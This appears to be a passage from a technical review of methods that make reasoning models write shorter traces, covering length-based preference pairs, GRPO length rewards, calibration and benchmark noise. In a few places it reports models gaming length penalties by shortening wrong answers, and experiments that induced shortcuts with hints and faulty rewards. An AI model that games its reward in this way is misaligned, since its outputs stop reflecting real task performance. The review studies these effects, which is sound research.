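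The two findings are compatible if the effect of NLL depends on the loss it is added to. Plain DPO makes most chosen traces less likely, and an NLL term counteracts that. LCPO averages over tokens, which should reduce the problem, so an NLL term helps less and mostly interferes with learning the preference. An NLL term may also help at a moderate weight but hinder training when it dominates the loss.

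Truncation may have made NLL look worse in LCPO's experiments. The training context was barely longer than the average chosen trace, so many chosen traces probably lost their endings, and a model can't learn when to stop from text that breaks off. Settling this question would require training with DPO, DPO plus NLL, and LCPO on the same untruncated pairs, and tuning the learning rate for each.

### Rewarding short answers during training

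All these losses learn from traces that the model wrote before training began. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and each update uses recent ones. The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers to one question, gives each a reward r_i and computes its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

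Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A developer can encourage shorter answers by adding a length term to the reward.

Hong and colleagues compared LCPO with two such methods from 2025. L1 trains a model to respect a length stated in the prompt, and its L1-Max version treats that length as an upper limit. TrEff gives shorter correct answers a higher reward. The results are for 7B models:

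| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.8%, 1,677 tokens | 92.2%, 4,223 tokens | 88.0%, 6,966 tokens | 51.5%, 13,411 tokens |
| L1-Max | 92.4%, 1,640 | 88.8%, 2,016 | 75.9%, 3,197 | 25.0%, 3,560 |
| TrEff | 89.4%, 357 | 90.2%, 2,413 | 87.0%, 4,420 | 48.1%, 10,204 |
| LCPO | 93.0%, 796 | 91.4%, 2,033 | 86.9%, 3,108 | 48.8%, 6,892 |

L1-Max's accuracy on AIME was less than half the original model's, but the test doesn't suit a method meant to let the user choose the length. L1-Exact, the version that aims for the stated length instead of staying below it, averaged 3,320 tokens on GSM8K and 3,442 on AIME, so the researchers seem to have requested the same length on every benchmark. The AIME result shows only how L1 performs when a hard problem gets too few tokens.

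The figure also depends on the set-up. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, measured 39.3% for a 7B L1 model on the same competition with 3,390 tokens.

TrEff is a stronger competitor to LCPO. It got almost the same AIME score but used about 3,300 more tokens per answer, and it lost more accuracy on GSM8K. But TrEff came closer to the aim of saving tokens mainly on easy problems, because it cut length by 79% on GSM8K and only 24% on AIME, while LCPO cut it by about half on both.

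### Brevity rewards for correct answers only

A simple length penalty also applies to wrong answers, so a model can earn a slightly better reward by making its wrong answers shorter. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* by training Qwen3-1.7B for up to 1,200 steps under 11 reward designs. With a penalty on the length of every answer, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 68.0% and the average answer shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561. They count eight cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers, and all eight collapsed similarly.

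The paper traces the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only through the length term, and the division inflates those differences. For example, two wrong answers with penalties of 0.0010 and 0.0011 get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as a right answer and a wrong one would. Reducing the penalty doesn't help, because the division cancels the reduction. With two answers, the advantage is always exactly 1 in size, although the paper says it grows without limit as the two lengths converge, so the damage comes from giving trivial differences full weight.

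This explanation has a more serious problem. For the three runs that tested the weight of the wrong-answer term, the printed formula gives a wrong answer of length ℓ a reward of −β(1 − ℓ/L), where L is the maximum length. That reward rises with length, so it favours longer wrong answers. Either the formula is a misprint or the explanation can't account for those runs.

Limiting the length term to correct answers wasn't enough either. One such run stayed stable, ending at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens, but a second with a different random seed fell to 59.6% with 591 tokens. Lee and colleagues therefore designed ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), which gives a correct answer of length ℓ the reward

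$$r = 1 + \alpha_t \, g(\ell / B_t)$$

and a wrong answer no length term at all. The function g grows as the answer gets shorter. B_t is a length budget equal to 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight α_t starts at 0.02 and rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, but drops by 5% at a time if accuracy has fallen by two points or more.

ACOER cut the average length on MATH-500 by 62%, to 2,134 tokens, with accuracy at 88.4%. Some of that reduction came from reinforcement learning itself, since a run that rewarded only correctness shortened answers by 26%. ACOER cut length by 79% on the easiest level and 53% on the hardest, where accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The paper reports only one ACOER run, and one of the two simpler correct-only runs also stayed stable, so the results are weak evidence that the adaptive parts prevent collapse.

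A length term on wrong answers doesn't always cause collapse. ShorterBetter, by Yi and colleagues, penalises every answer for how far its length is from that of the shortest correct answer in the group, or from the average length if none is correct. The trained models wrote 50% to 80% less and largely kept their accuracy. The penalty also applies to answers that are too short, which may protect against collapse. Training also lasted only 200 to 300 steps, whereas the runs that varied the weight on wrong answers broke down between steps 600 and 1,000.

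### Brevity rewards for questions the model always solves

LCPO's rule of using only questions that the model solves in every sample also has an online counterpart. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first examines why reasoning models overthink easy questions. When every answer in a group is correct, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the question has no direct effect on training. Yet answers to such questions grew longer during ordinary reinforcement learning. The model used words such as "wait" and "however" more often on hard questions, where they may help, and the habit spread to easy ones.

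Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT) leaves the reward function unchanged and truncates unusually long responses. The model responds to each question 32 times. If all 32 responses are correct, DOT computes the mean and standard deviation of their lengths and shortens any response longer than the mean plus three standard deviations to that limit, provided this removes at least 32 tokens. With a mean of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 300, DOT would cut a 2,400-token response at token 1,900. If the cut removes the final answer, the reward drops from 1 to 0.

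DOT cuts only about 0.5% of answers, but each cut has a strong effect because GRPO gives a single failure among 32 answers an advantage of about −5.6 and each of the others about +0.2. The cuts also made the model's word choice much less varied, so Wu and colleagues added a penalty on abrupt changes to the tokens most responsible.

DOT never cuts answers to questions that the model sometimes fails, yet answers to hard problems also became much shorter. With a training cap of 8,192 tokens, the 7B model's average length on AIME 2024 fell from 13,088 tokens to 4,903, while accuracy rose from 55.1% to 62.6%. The model may have learned to be brief on easy questions and carried this over to hard ones, as happened with LCPO, but the cap also penalises long answers to hard questions. A stricter cap of 4,096 tokens shortened AIME answers to 2,958 tokens and left accuracy almost unchanged at 54.8%.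 For the 32B model, the stricter cap reduced AIME accuracy from 72.4% to 65.3%, while with the looser cap it was 73.2%.

Intern-S2-Preview, the 35B model from 2026 that learns brevity only on questions it has largely mastered, follows a similar principle.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) replaces length rewards with a token limit shared by several problems. The reward is the number of correct answers completed within the limit, divided by the number of problems. Suppose the model has three problems and 4,000 tokens. An extra check on the first problem doesn't reduce the reward if all three answers still fit. The check lowers the reward by a third of the maximum if it crowds out a correct third answer, and raises it by the same amount if it corrects the first. An explicit length penalty would penalize the check in every case. Shorter reasoning is better only if it still gives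 correct answers.

### Fixed pairs or fresh samples

The on-policy method from Zhao and colleagues (not the team behind BPPO) helps separate the effect of fresh data from that of the loss. The model answers each question several times, and training applies only an NLL loss to the correct answers of at most 3,500 tokens, without using rejected answers or advantages. The updated model then answers new questions.

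Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5B model's output fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. The 7B model's output fell by 70%, and its accuracy fell by half a point. Training with NLL can therefore shorten output very effectively when the data is fresh.

To test how much fresh samples matter, Zhao and colleagues also trained the 7B model on larger fixed batches. They collected enough answers for 50 steps, trained on them, and repeated this seven times with the same filter and loss. Length fell only modestly, and accuracy dropped substantially. This fits the small length reductions on MATH-500 from fine-tuning in LCPO's comparison and in Chen and colleagues' experiment, though Pan and colleagues got a much larger one. On fixed data, the contrast with a rejected trace seems to provide much of the benefit that fresh samples provide online.

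Several 2026 results come from the same 7B model that LCPO used, which allows a rough comparison across papers:

| Method | Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCPO | About 400 fixed pairs | 91.4%, 2,033 tokens | 48.8%, 6,892 tokens | 36.9%, 8,187 tokens |
| On-policy fine-tuning | Fresh answers | 91.4%, 1,178 | 52.6%, 4,594 | 40.0%, 4,039 |
| DOT, 4K cap | Fresh answers | 93.4%, 1,008 | 54.8%, 2,958 | 41.1%, 2,835 |
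| DOT, 8K cap | Fresh answers | 94.3%, 1,293 | 62.6%, 4,903 | 48.5%, 5,464 |

The papers' scores for the untrained model range from 51.5% to 55.1% on AIME 2024, which is close enough for this comparison. The online methods are more accurate than LCPO on both competitions and use far fewer tokens, so LCPO's advantage over L1 and TrEff doesn't extend to newer online methods. DOT's accuracy also improves because its training rewards correct answers to hard questions, which are absent from LCPO's training data.

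Online training is more likely to shorten answers uncontrollably, as happened in the BPPO experiment. Zhao and colleagues found that dividing each answer's loss by its own length gave short answers more weight per token, and both length and accuracy fell almost to zero after about 250 steps. Training stayed stable when they divided by the length of the longest answer in the batch instead. Sampling at temperatures below 1 also shortened answers too much.

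Fixed pairs are less prone to this and still need little compute, with LCPO taking only about 10 processor-hours. But online methods are coming to need less compute too. On-policy fine-tuning needed only about 30% of the training time of ThinkPrune, a comparable reinforcement learning method. Each ACOER run took about 48 processor-hours, though on a smaller model and a different processor.

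## Effects on premature confidence and confident error

Studies of length pairs mostly report accuracy and token counts. These don't measure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or started with one, or whether it shows any doubt when it is wrong. A model could write half as much and keep its accuracy, yet start with an answer more often and show less doubt when it is wrong.

### Settling time, calibration and unflagged errors

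Settling time is how far into a trace the model fixes on its final answer. Calibration is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The unflagged error rate is how often it gives a wrong answer without signalling doubt. Each can change without the others. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, reports 90% confidence every time and gets 90 right. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the ten wrong answers from the rest. It may also have settled on those answers early or late in the trace.

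The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|,$$

where bin b holds n_b of the N answers. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model that always reports 90% has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

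Researchers measure when a model settles on an answer by cutting its trace short, making it answer immediately and comparing that answer with its final one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applied this test to models choosing actions and found that the preferred action settled a median of 49% of the way through the trace. The text of a trace is a poor guide to when the model settles. In all but one of the 753 decisions where the text announced a choice, the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

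Asking a model how confident it is doesn't reliably reveal when it is taking a shortcut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* used hints and faulty rewards to make models take shortcuts, then tried to detect the shortcuts from early confidence. On mathematics, two kinds of self-reported confidence scored below 0.5 AUROC, which is worse than chance, in five of six tests. A measure based on the concentration of the model's answer probabilities scored between 0.78 and 0.90.

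An early choice can also be weak. Among the mistakes in *The Image Still Has a Say*, the right option had a slightly higher average probability than the wrong one before any reasoning. A quarter of the way through the trace, the wrong option was ahead, but only by 0.285 to 0.266.

### Early settling and flawed reasoning

Gai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on four benchmarks. They cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, sampled several immediate answers at each point and recorded the share that matched the final answer. For each trace, they computed the rank correlation between the position of the cut and this share. A correlation of 1 means the share rose at every step, and they counted a correlation below 0.4 as premature confidence.

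Another model, o3-mini, split each trace into single statements and checked each one against the question and the statements before it. The table gives the average number of flaws per trace.

| Benchmark | Premature confidence | Gradually rising confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (commonsense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
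| MuSR (long stories and puzzles) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The gap is large on CSQA, moderate on LSAT and small on the other two. On CSQA, it remained when DeepSeek-R1 checked the traces. Among correct CSQA answers, with the cut-off at 0.5, 12.5% of prematurely confident traces had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the trace's own reasoning, as one would expect if the reasoning had no influence on the answer. But the result is only a correlation, and on easy questions a model may know the answer and then explain it carelessly.

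The rank correlation also reflects only the shape of the confidence curve, not its level. If agreement climbs steadily from 90% to 100%, the correlation is 1 and the trace counts as gradual, even though the model had nearly settled on an answer before it wrote anything. A trace whose agreement fluctuates around 30% until the last checkpoint has an average correlation of about 0.25 and counts as premature, although the model settled only at the end. Such cases are probably a minority, since a second measure that partly accounts for level agreed with the rank correlation on more than 87% of traces.

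### Telling premature confidence from overthinking

A long stretch of text that doesn't change the answer is not enough to show premature confidence. In the invented trace for x = √(11 − 2x) + 4, the model settles on 5 at token 450 of 1,600 (28% of the way through), after finding and checking both candidates, so the remaining 1,150 tokens are overthinking. The answer would be premature if the model had settled on 5 before checking.

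When settling time is measured as a share of the trace, shortening traces can appear to reduce premature confidence even if the model settles no later. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on its own shortest correct traces and forced an answer every 2,048 tokens, before and after training. On 1,276 hard problems, the share of reasoning that came after the answer had settled fell from 54% to 41%, because 86% of the tokens saved came from that part. The part before settling also shrank by 12%, so in tokens the model settled slightly earlier. Correct-correct pairs also favour short correct traces, so they would probably have a similar effect, though Lorup used no rejected traces.

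The experiment also suggests that training on short traces did not mainly teach the model to guess early. When the original model was forced to answer at the lengths where the trained model stopped, it got 64 fewer of the hard problems right. The trained model's reasoning had become more efficient, though the experiment covered only this one model.

One can tell only in hindsight whether a reasoning trace has settled on an answer. When Lorup stopped the original model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by as much as 9.2 points, because some traces that looked settled would have gone on to reach a better answer.

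### Rewarding confidence that rises gradually

Gai and colleagues turned their measurement into a reinforcement learning method called progressive confidence shaping. During GRPO training, they cut each trace at six evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten answers at each. They then adjusted the trace's advantage A:

$$\tilde{A} = A - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5).$$

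Here c_k is the share of answers at point k that are correct, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. In training they compared the sampled answers with the answer key and not with the model's own final answer, partly because this let them reuse the existing answer checker. The choice matters, as some invented traces with η = 1 show:

| Trace | Share correct at the six points | Change in advantage |
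|---|---|---|
| Right answer from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Right answer emerges gradually | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | +0.70 |
| Right answer found by the fourth point, then checked | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | +0.90 |
| Right answer found at the very end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | +0.50 |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Right answer abandoned halfway | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.90 |

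A trace that commits to a wrong answer at the start gets no adjustment and loses reward only for being wrong, so the method doesn't directly target confident errors made early.

The adjustment can also favour overthinking, because it is largest when the model reaches its answer around the middle of the trace. If the model starts answering 5 only after checking both candidates, the full 1,600-token trace gains 0.80, while the version that stops at 530 tokens gains 0.50. A developer who also wanted shorter traces would need a separate length reward.

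Accuracy nevertheless improved in every setting. Countdown, the first task in the table, asks the model to combine given numbers into a target.

| Model | Test | Ordinary GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown, hard | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown, easy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science questions | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Science questions | 73.9% | 76.8% |
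| Qwen3-8B | Science questions | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard mathematics | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2025, solved at least once in 64 attempts | 36.7% | 43.3% |

The hard Countdown result is by far the strongest, but some of that gain came from partial credit for wrong traces that passed through the right answer. Applying the adjustment only to correct traces reduced the gain from 42 points to 24. The AIME gain is two questions out of 30. The 8B model's gain on science questions starts from a weak baseline, since without shaping the 8B model scored below the 4B model.

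Reasoning also improved on hard Countdown, where the share of traces with at least one flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5% overall and from 23.5% to 9.2% among traces with correct answers. The average of the weighted sum in the formula, which the paper calls the premature confidence score, fell from −0.018 to −0.298. Part of this drop comes from higher accuracy, because a trace that is wrong throughout scores zero. If wrong traces contribute roughly nothing, the average per correct trace fell from about −0.09 to −0.49, so correct answers also emerged more gradually.

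The method had a smaller effect on how often the model acknowledged misleading hints. When the researchers planted such hints in AIME questions, the 7B model acknowledged them in 22.2% of traces, up from 15.2%.

### Whether longer traces undo an early mistake

DAST's incorrect-incorrect pairs favour the longer of two wrong traces, regardless of when the model settled on its answer. Training on them therefore may not reduce premature confidence, and could teach a model to defend the same wrong answer at greater length. This is an inference from how the pairs work, not an experimental result. The pairs might help if the longer wrong traces were mostly ones in which the model changed its mind several times.

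In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) ran a small test of whether extended thinking corrects an early mistake. Jo asked Qwen3-8B 210 times whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, using five system prompts and turning on extended thinking for half of the runs. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving ten times. Depending on the prompt, it was wrong in 85% to 100% of sampled responses with thinking on, and the range was the same with thinking off.

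Thinking helped a little, since nine of the ten correct answers came with it on. It seemed to help much more in an earlier run capped at 1,024 tokens, but only because the cap cut off many responses before they reached an answer. Jo's test covers one question and one 8B model. The error was overlooking a condition rather than miscalculating, so the test provides little evidence about mathematics.

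Other studies vary how long a model thinks and measure its confidence, with mixed results:

- *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how certain experts were about climate statements. Its overconfidence rose from 6 to 21.3 percentage points as its thinking budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens.
- *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. More effort made them more confident in those wrong answers, with ECE rising by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.
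- *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on tasks with several valid solutions. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, while short reasoning stayed overconfident as tasks got harder.
- *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence before and after solving. Calibration often improved, but on logic problems Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE worsened from 0.341 to 0.472.

None of these experiments trains a model to write more. They do make it hard to assume that longer traces bring better-founded confidence.

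### What DPO does to error detection

Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, measured unflagged errors directly. They had Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct solve GSM8K problems, then check each answer and return PASS or FAIL. One version was trained with DPO on pairs in which a correct solution is preferred over an incorrect one. Another was trained on pairs in which an accurate verdict is preferred over an inaccurate one. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

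| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.1% | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 39 of 291 (13.4%) |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |

DPO on solutions reduced the model's errors from 59 to 47, but the number it failed to flag rose from 19 to 26. The share of errors it flagged therefore fell from 68% to 45%. Training may have removed the errors that were easiest to spot, but that can't explain the whole drop. Even if the original model had flagged all 12 of the removed errors, 28 of the remaining 47 (60%) would still have been flagged.

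The model trained on verdicts, by contrast, flagged fewer answers of both kinds, and its FAIL verdicts became more reliable. 68% of them were correct, compared with 51% for the original model and 40% for the model trained on solutions. These rates are rough because each model made only 41 to 59 errors. The training pairs also contrasted right answers with wrong ones, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of training on pairs that differ in length.

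Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared training methods on the same data with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On multiple-choice and classification tasks, they calculated confidence from the probabilities of the possible answers. On GSM8K and trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The first three columns are averages over seven tasks.

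| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.773 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.897 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.799 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.629 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but both methods lowered ECE, and GRPO's average AUROC barely changed. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which brought accuracy closer to the models' already high confidence. DPO made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but almost all of the average drop comes from GSM8K, since gains and losses on the other six tasks nearly cancel out.

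The rejected responses for GSM8K were empty strings, so these pairs are quite unlike pairs of full traces with different lengths. Empty strings alone can't explain the drop, because the trivia questions also used them and AUROC rose on one of the two trivia tasks. Fine-tuning's advantage may not carry over to an NLL term either, because the fine-tuning data included examples of the model judging its own answers, which trained the model directly on the confidence measure.

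*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart as accuracy rose. Replacing preference pairs with online training may therefore not avoid the problem.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested answer checkers, counted confident errors on 22,267 factual questions. They defined a confident error as a wrong answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95, the same average LCPO uses. Models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after post-training as before. For Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 50 to 1,768. Post-training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as preference training, so DPO isn't responsible for all of the increase.

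They also trained Mistral-7B with a version of DPO that limits how far the chosen response can pull ahead of the rejected one. The resulting model made up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than one trained with standard DPO. The experiment used short factual answers, and nobody seems to have tried the limit on reasoning traces.

### Why preference training might raise confidence

When DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely, the lost probability may go to the response that was already most likely. *MaPPO* (2025) describes earlier work on this "squeezing effect". If that response is wrong, this shift makes the model more confident in the error.

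*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites two other explanations. Reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that sound confident, whether or not they are right, and optimising for preferences can crowd out alternative answers that might be correct. Labelling length pairs with a script avoids the reward model's bias, but training on those pairs can still crowd out alternatives.

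Incorrect-incorrect pairs also risk making the model more confident in wrong answers, since the chosen trace ends in one and training may make that trace more likely. The effect may be small because the answer is only a few tokens out of thousands, but tests of DAST-style pairs should measure the probability of wrong answers as well as their length.

### Pairs selected by confidence

At least one method uses confidence to select length pairs. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CAT* (Confidence-Adaptive Thinking), used the same two kinds of pairs as DAST but ranked them partly by self-certainty. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the trace, and is higher when the model strongly favours a few tokens. With C for self-certainty, the score of a pair is

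$$s = \pm\,(r_w - r_l)(C_w - C_l),$$

where r is 1/length for a correct trace and −1/length for an incorrect one. The sign is positive for correct-correct pairs and negative for incorrect-incorrect ones. Among correct traces, CAT therefore favours short, certain traces over long, uncertain ones. Among incorrect traces, it favours long, uncertain ones over short, certain ones.

The self-certainty term can change which pair scores highest. Suppose the 500-token wrong trace in the eight-trace example has a self-certainty of 18, the 1,200-token one 15 and the 3,000-token one 16. The pair that prefers the 3,000-token trace to the 500-token one has a score of (1/500 − 1/3,000) × (18 − 16) ≈ 0.0033. The pair that prefers the 1,200-token trace to the 500-token one has a score of (1/500 − 1/1,200) × (18 − 15) = 0.0035, so CAT ranks it higher, although the difference in length is much smaller. CAT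 also changes the SimPO loss to give short, certain wrong traces more weight.

Incorrect-incorrect pairs made up 6.9% of the data for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The results are averages over three runs:

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.7%, 3,657 tokens | 53.3%, 12,831 tokens | 49.2%, 8,553 tokens |
| CAT | 93.9%, 2,431 | 58.9%, 9,880 | 54.0%, 7,781 |
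| CAT without self-certainty | 92.6%, 2,511 | 50.0%, 10,507 | 49.5%, 7,561 |

Removing self-certainty from both the selection and the loss lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks and barely changed length on two of them. The difference on AIME is eight correct attempts out of 90, which could be partly chance, but the drop across all three benchmarks suggests that confidence adds useful information.

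Jiang and colleagues evaluated the CAT-trained models by accuracy and length, so it is unclear whether the models' wrong answers became less confident. Self-certainty is also an average over the whole trace, so it can't show when the model settled on an answer. A model may score high throughout a trace whether it writes fluent algebra towards a wrong answer or reasons carefully to a right one.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, built preference pairs that target confidence. Their model lists the factual claims in a long answer, with a confidence for each. A larger model then corrects the confidence statements without changing the claims. The corrected version becomes the chosen response for DPO. On a test of written biographies, DPO cut ECE from 0.438 to 0.195 and raised AUROC from 0.618 to 0.688. The original model's ECE was lower, at 0.124, so DPO mostly reversed calibration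 error that earlier training stages had added. Even so, DPO can improve calibration when the two responses differ mainly in confidence.

Confidence can also be used just to filter labels. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) sampled seven answers for each example and kept only the examples on which enough answers agreed, to avoid training on wrong labels.

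There seem to be no published preference pairs selected by when a trace settles on its answer. A researcher could build them by probing sampled traces as Gai and colleagues did, then matching two traces with equally correct answers and similar lengths and preferring the one whose answer emerged from its reasoning. With six checkpoints per trace and ten answers at each checkpoint, 16 traces per question would need 960 short probes, which is a lot for a method that appeals mainly because it takes little compute.

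## Measuring length and accuracy together

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, but papers measure length in different ways. Some average it over all answers and others only over the correct ones. The compression ratio is the trained model's average length divided by the original model's. For example, a fall from 4,000 tokens to 2,400 gives a ratio of 0.6, which is a 40% reduction.

### Which answers to average over

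Suppose a test has eight easy questions and two hard ones, and training lets the model solve the hard ones too:

| | Easy questions (8) | Hard questions (2) | Accuracy | Mean length, all answers | Mean length, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Right, 1,000 tokens each | Wrong, 9,000 tokens each | 80% | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| After | Right, 900 tokens each | Right, 8,000 tokens each | 100% | 2,320 | 2,320 |

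The trained model uses fewer tokens on every question, but its average over correct answers more than doubles because it now includes the hard questions. The same effect can make a model that has stopped solving hard questions look more efficient. Averaging over all answers avoids this, though a few wrong answers that reach the length limit can dominate the average. A third option is to compare only questions that both models solve. Here that average falls from 1,000 tokens to 900, but it leaves out the hard questions.

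Pan and colleagues use this effect to explain why ChainPrune's answers sometimes look longer than those of competing methods. On MATH-500, ChainPrune's correct answers average 2,170 tokens, compared with 1,891 for a model fine-tuned on short traces. Over all answers, ChainPrune's average is lower, at 2,643 tokens compared with 2,717. The effect probably explains only part of the gap in correct-answer length. ChainPrune solved about 11 more questions per run, and those answers would have to average about 13,700 tokens to explain the whole gap. The two models' wrong answers averaged only about 8,900 and 10,900 tokens.

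Compression ratios also depend on whether they are averaged across benchmarks or calculated from total tokens. If token use falls from 1,000 to 500 on one benchmark and from 10,000 to 9,500 on another, the average of the two percentage savings is 27.5%, but total token use falls by only 9%.

### Noise on small benchmarks

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error of a single run is √(0.6 × 0.4/30), or about 9 points. In the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored anywhere from 30% to 70% across repeated runs on AIME 2025, which also has 30 questions.

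The error comes partly from which answers the model happens to sample and partly from which questions happen to be on the exam. If p_i is the model's chance of solving question i, the variance of its average score over K runs on n questions is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\text{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{nK}.$$

More runs shrink only the second term. For a model that averages 60%, the two numerators add up to 0.24. If they are 0.16 and 0.08, going from one run to 16 cuts the sampling part of the standard error from 5.2 points to 1.3, but the total standard error falls only from 8.9 points to 7.4.

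Measurements of the variation from sampling fit the formula. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024. From that figure, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.2 points between averages of eight runs and 1.1 between averages of 32. For other models, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports 2.0 points between averages of eight runs, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 0.7 to 1.2 between averages of 32.

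Sixteen runs therefore give a fairly good idea of whether training helped on these 30 questions. Both models face the same exam, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The runs don't show whether training would help on a different exam. *A Sober Look* found that two 1.5B models trained with reinforcement learning improved on AIME 2024, but their gains did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. Pooling several years of questions still leaves a wide margin of error. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* ran the same 7B model 16 times on 90 AIME questions, and the 95% interval around its score of 48.3% was 40.1% to 56.5%.

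Repeated tests of one trained model also can't show how much the result depends on the training run. One of the length rewards that Lee and colleagues tested was stable with one random seed and collapsed with another.

Large savings in length are easier to establish than small changes in accuracy. On AIME 2024, Yuan and colleagues report that LoCo saved about 6,100 tokens per answer and raised accuracy by 3.3 points. If the spreads they give for their eight runs are standard deviations, the saving is about 12 times its standard error, while the accuracy gain is only 1.2 times its standard error.

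### Output caps and greedy decoding

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with its long reasoning mode off, varying only the cap on output length. Accuracy was 51.6% with a 256-token cap, which cut off 59% of answers, and 93.2% with a 1,024-token cap, which cut off almost none. In a separate run with reasoning on, a 256-token cap cut off every response, and accuracy was 8.4%.

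A tight token cap favours the model that writes less, as in An and colleagues' tests, and hides part of the saving. Suppose the original model needs 12,000 tokens to solve a problem and the trained one needs 7,000, a saving of 42%. Under a cap of 8,192, the original's length counts as 8,192, so the measured saving is only 15%. Verma recommends raising the cap until almost no answers reach it and accuracy levels off, then reporting the cap, the distribution of lengths and the share of answers cut off.

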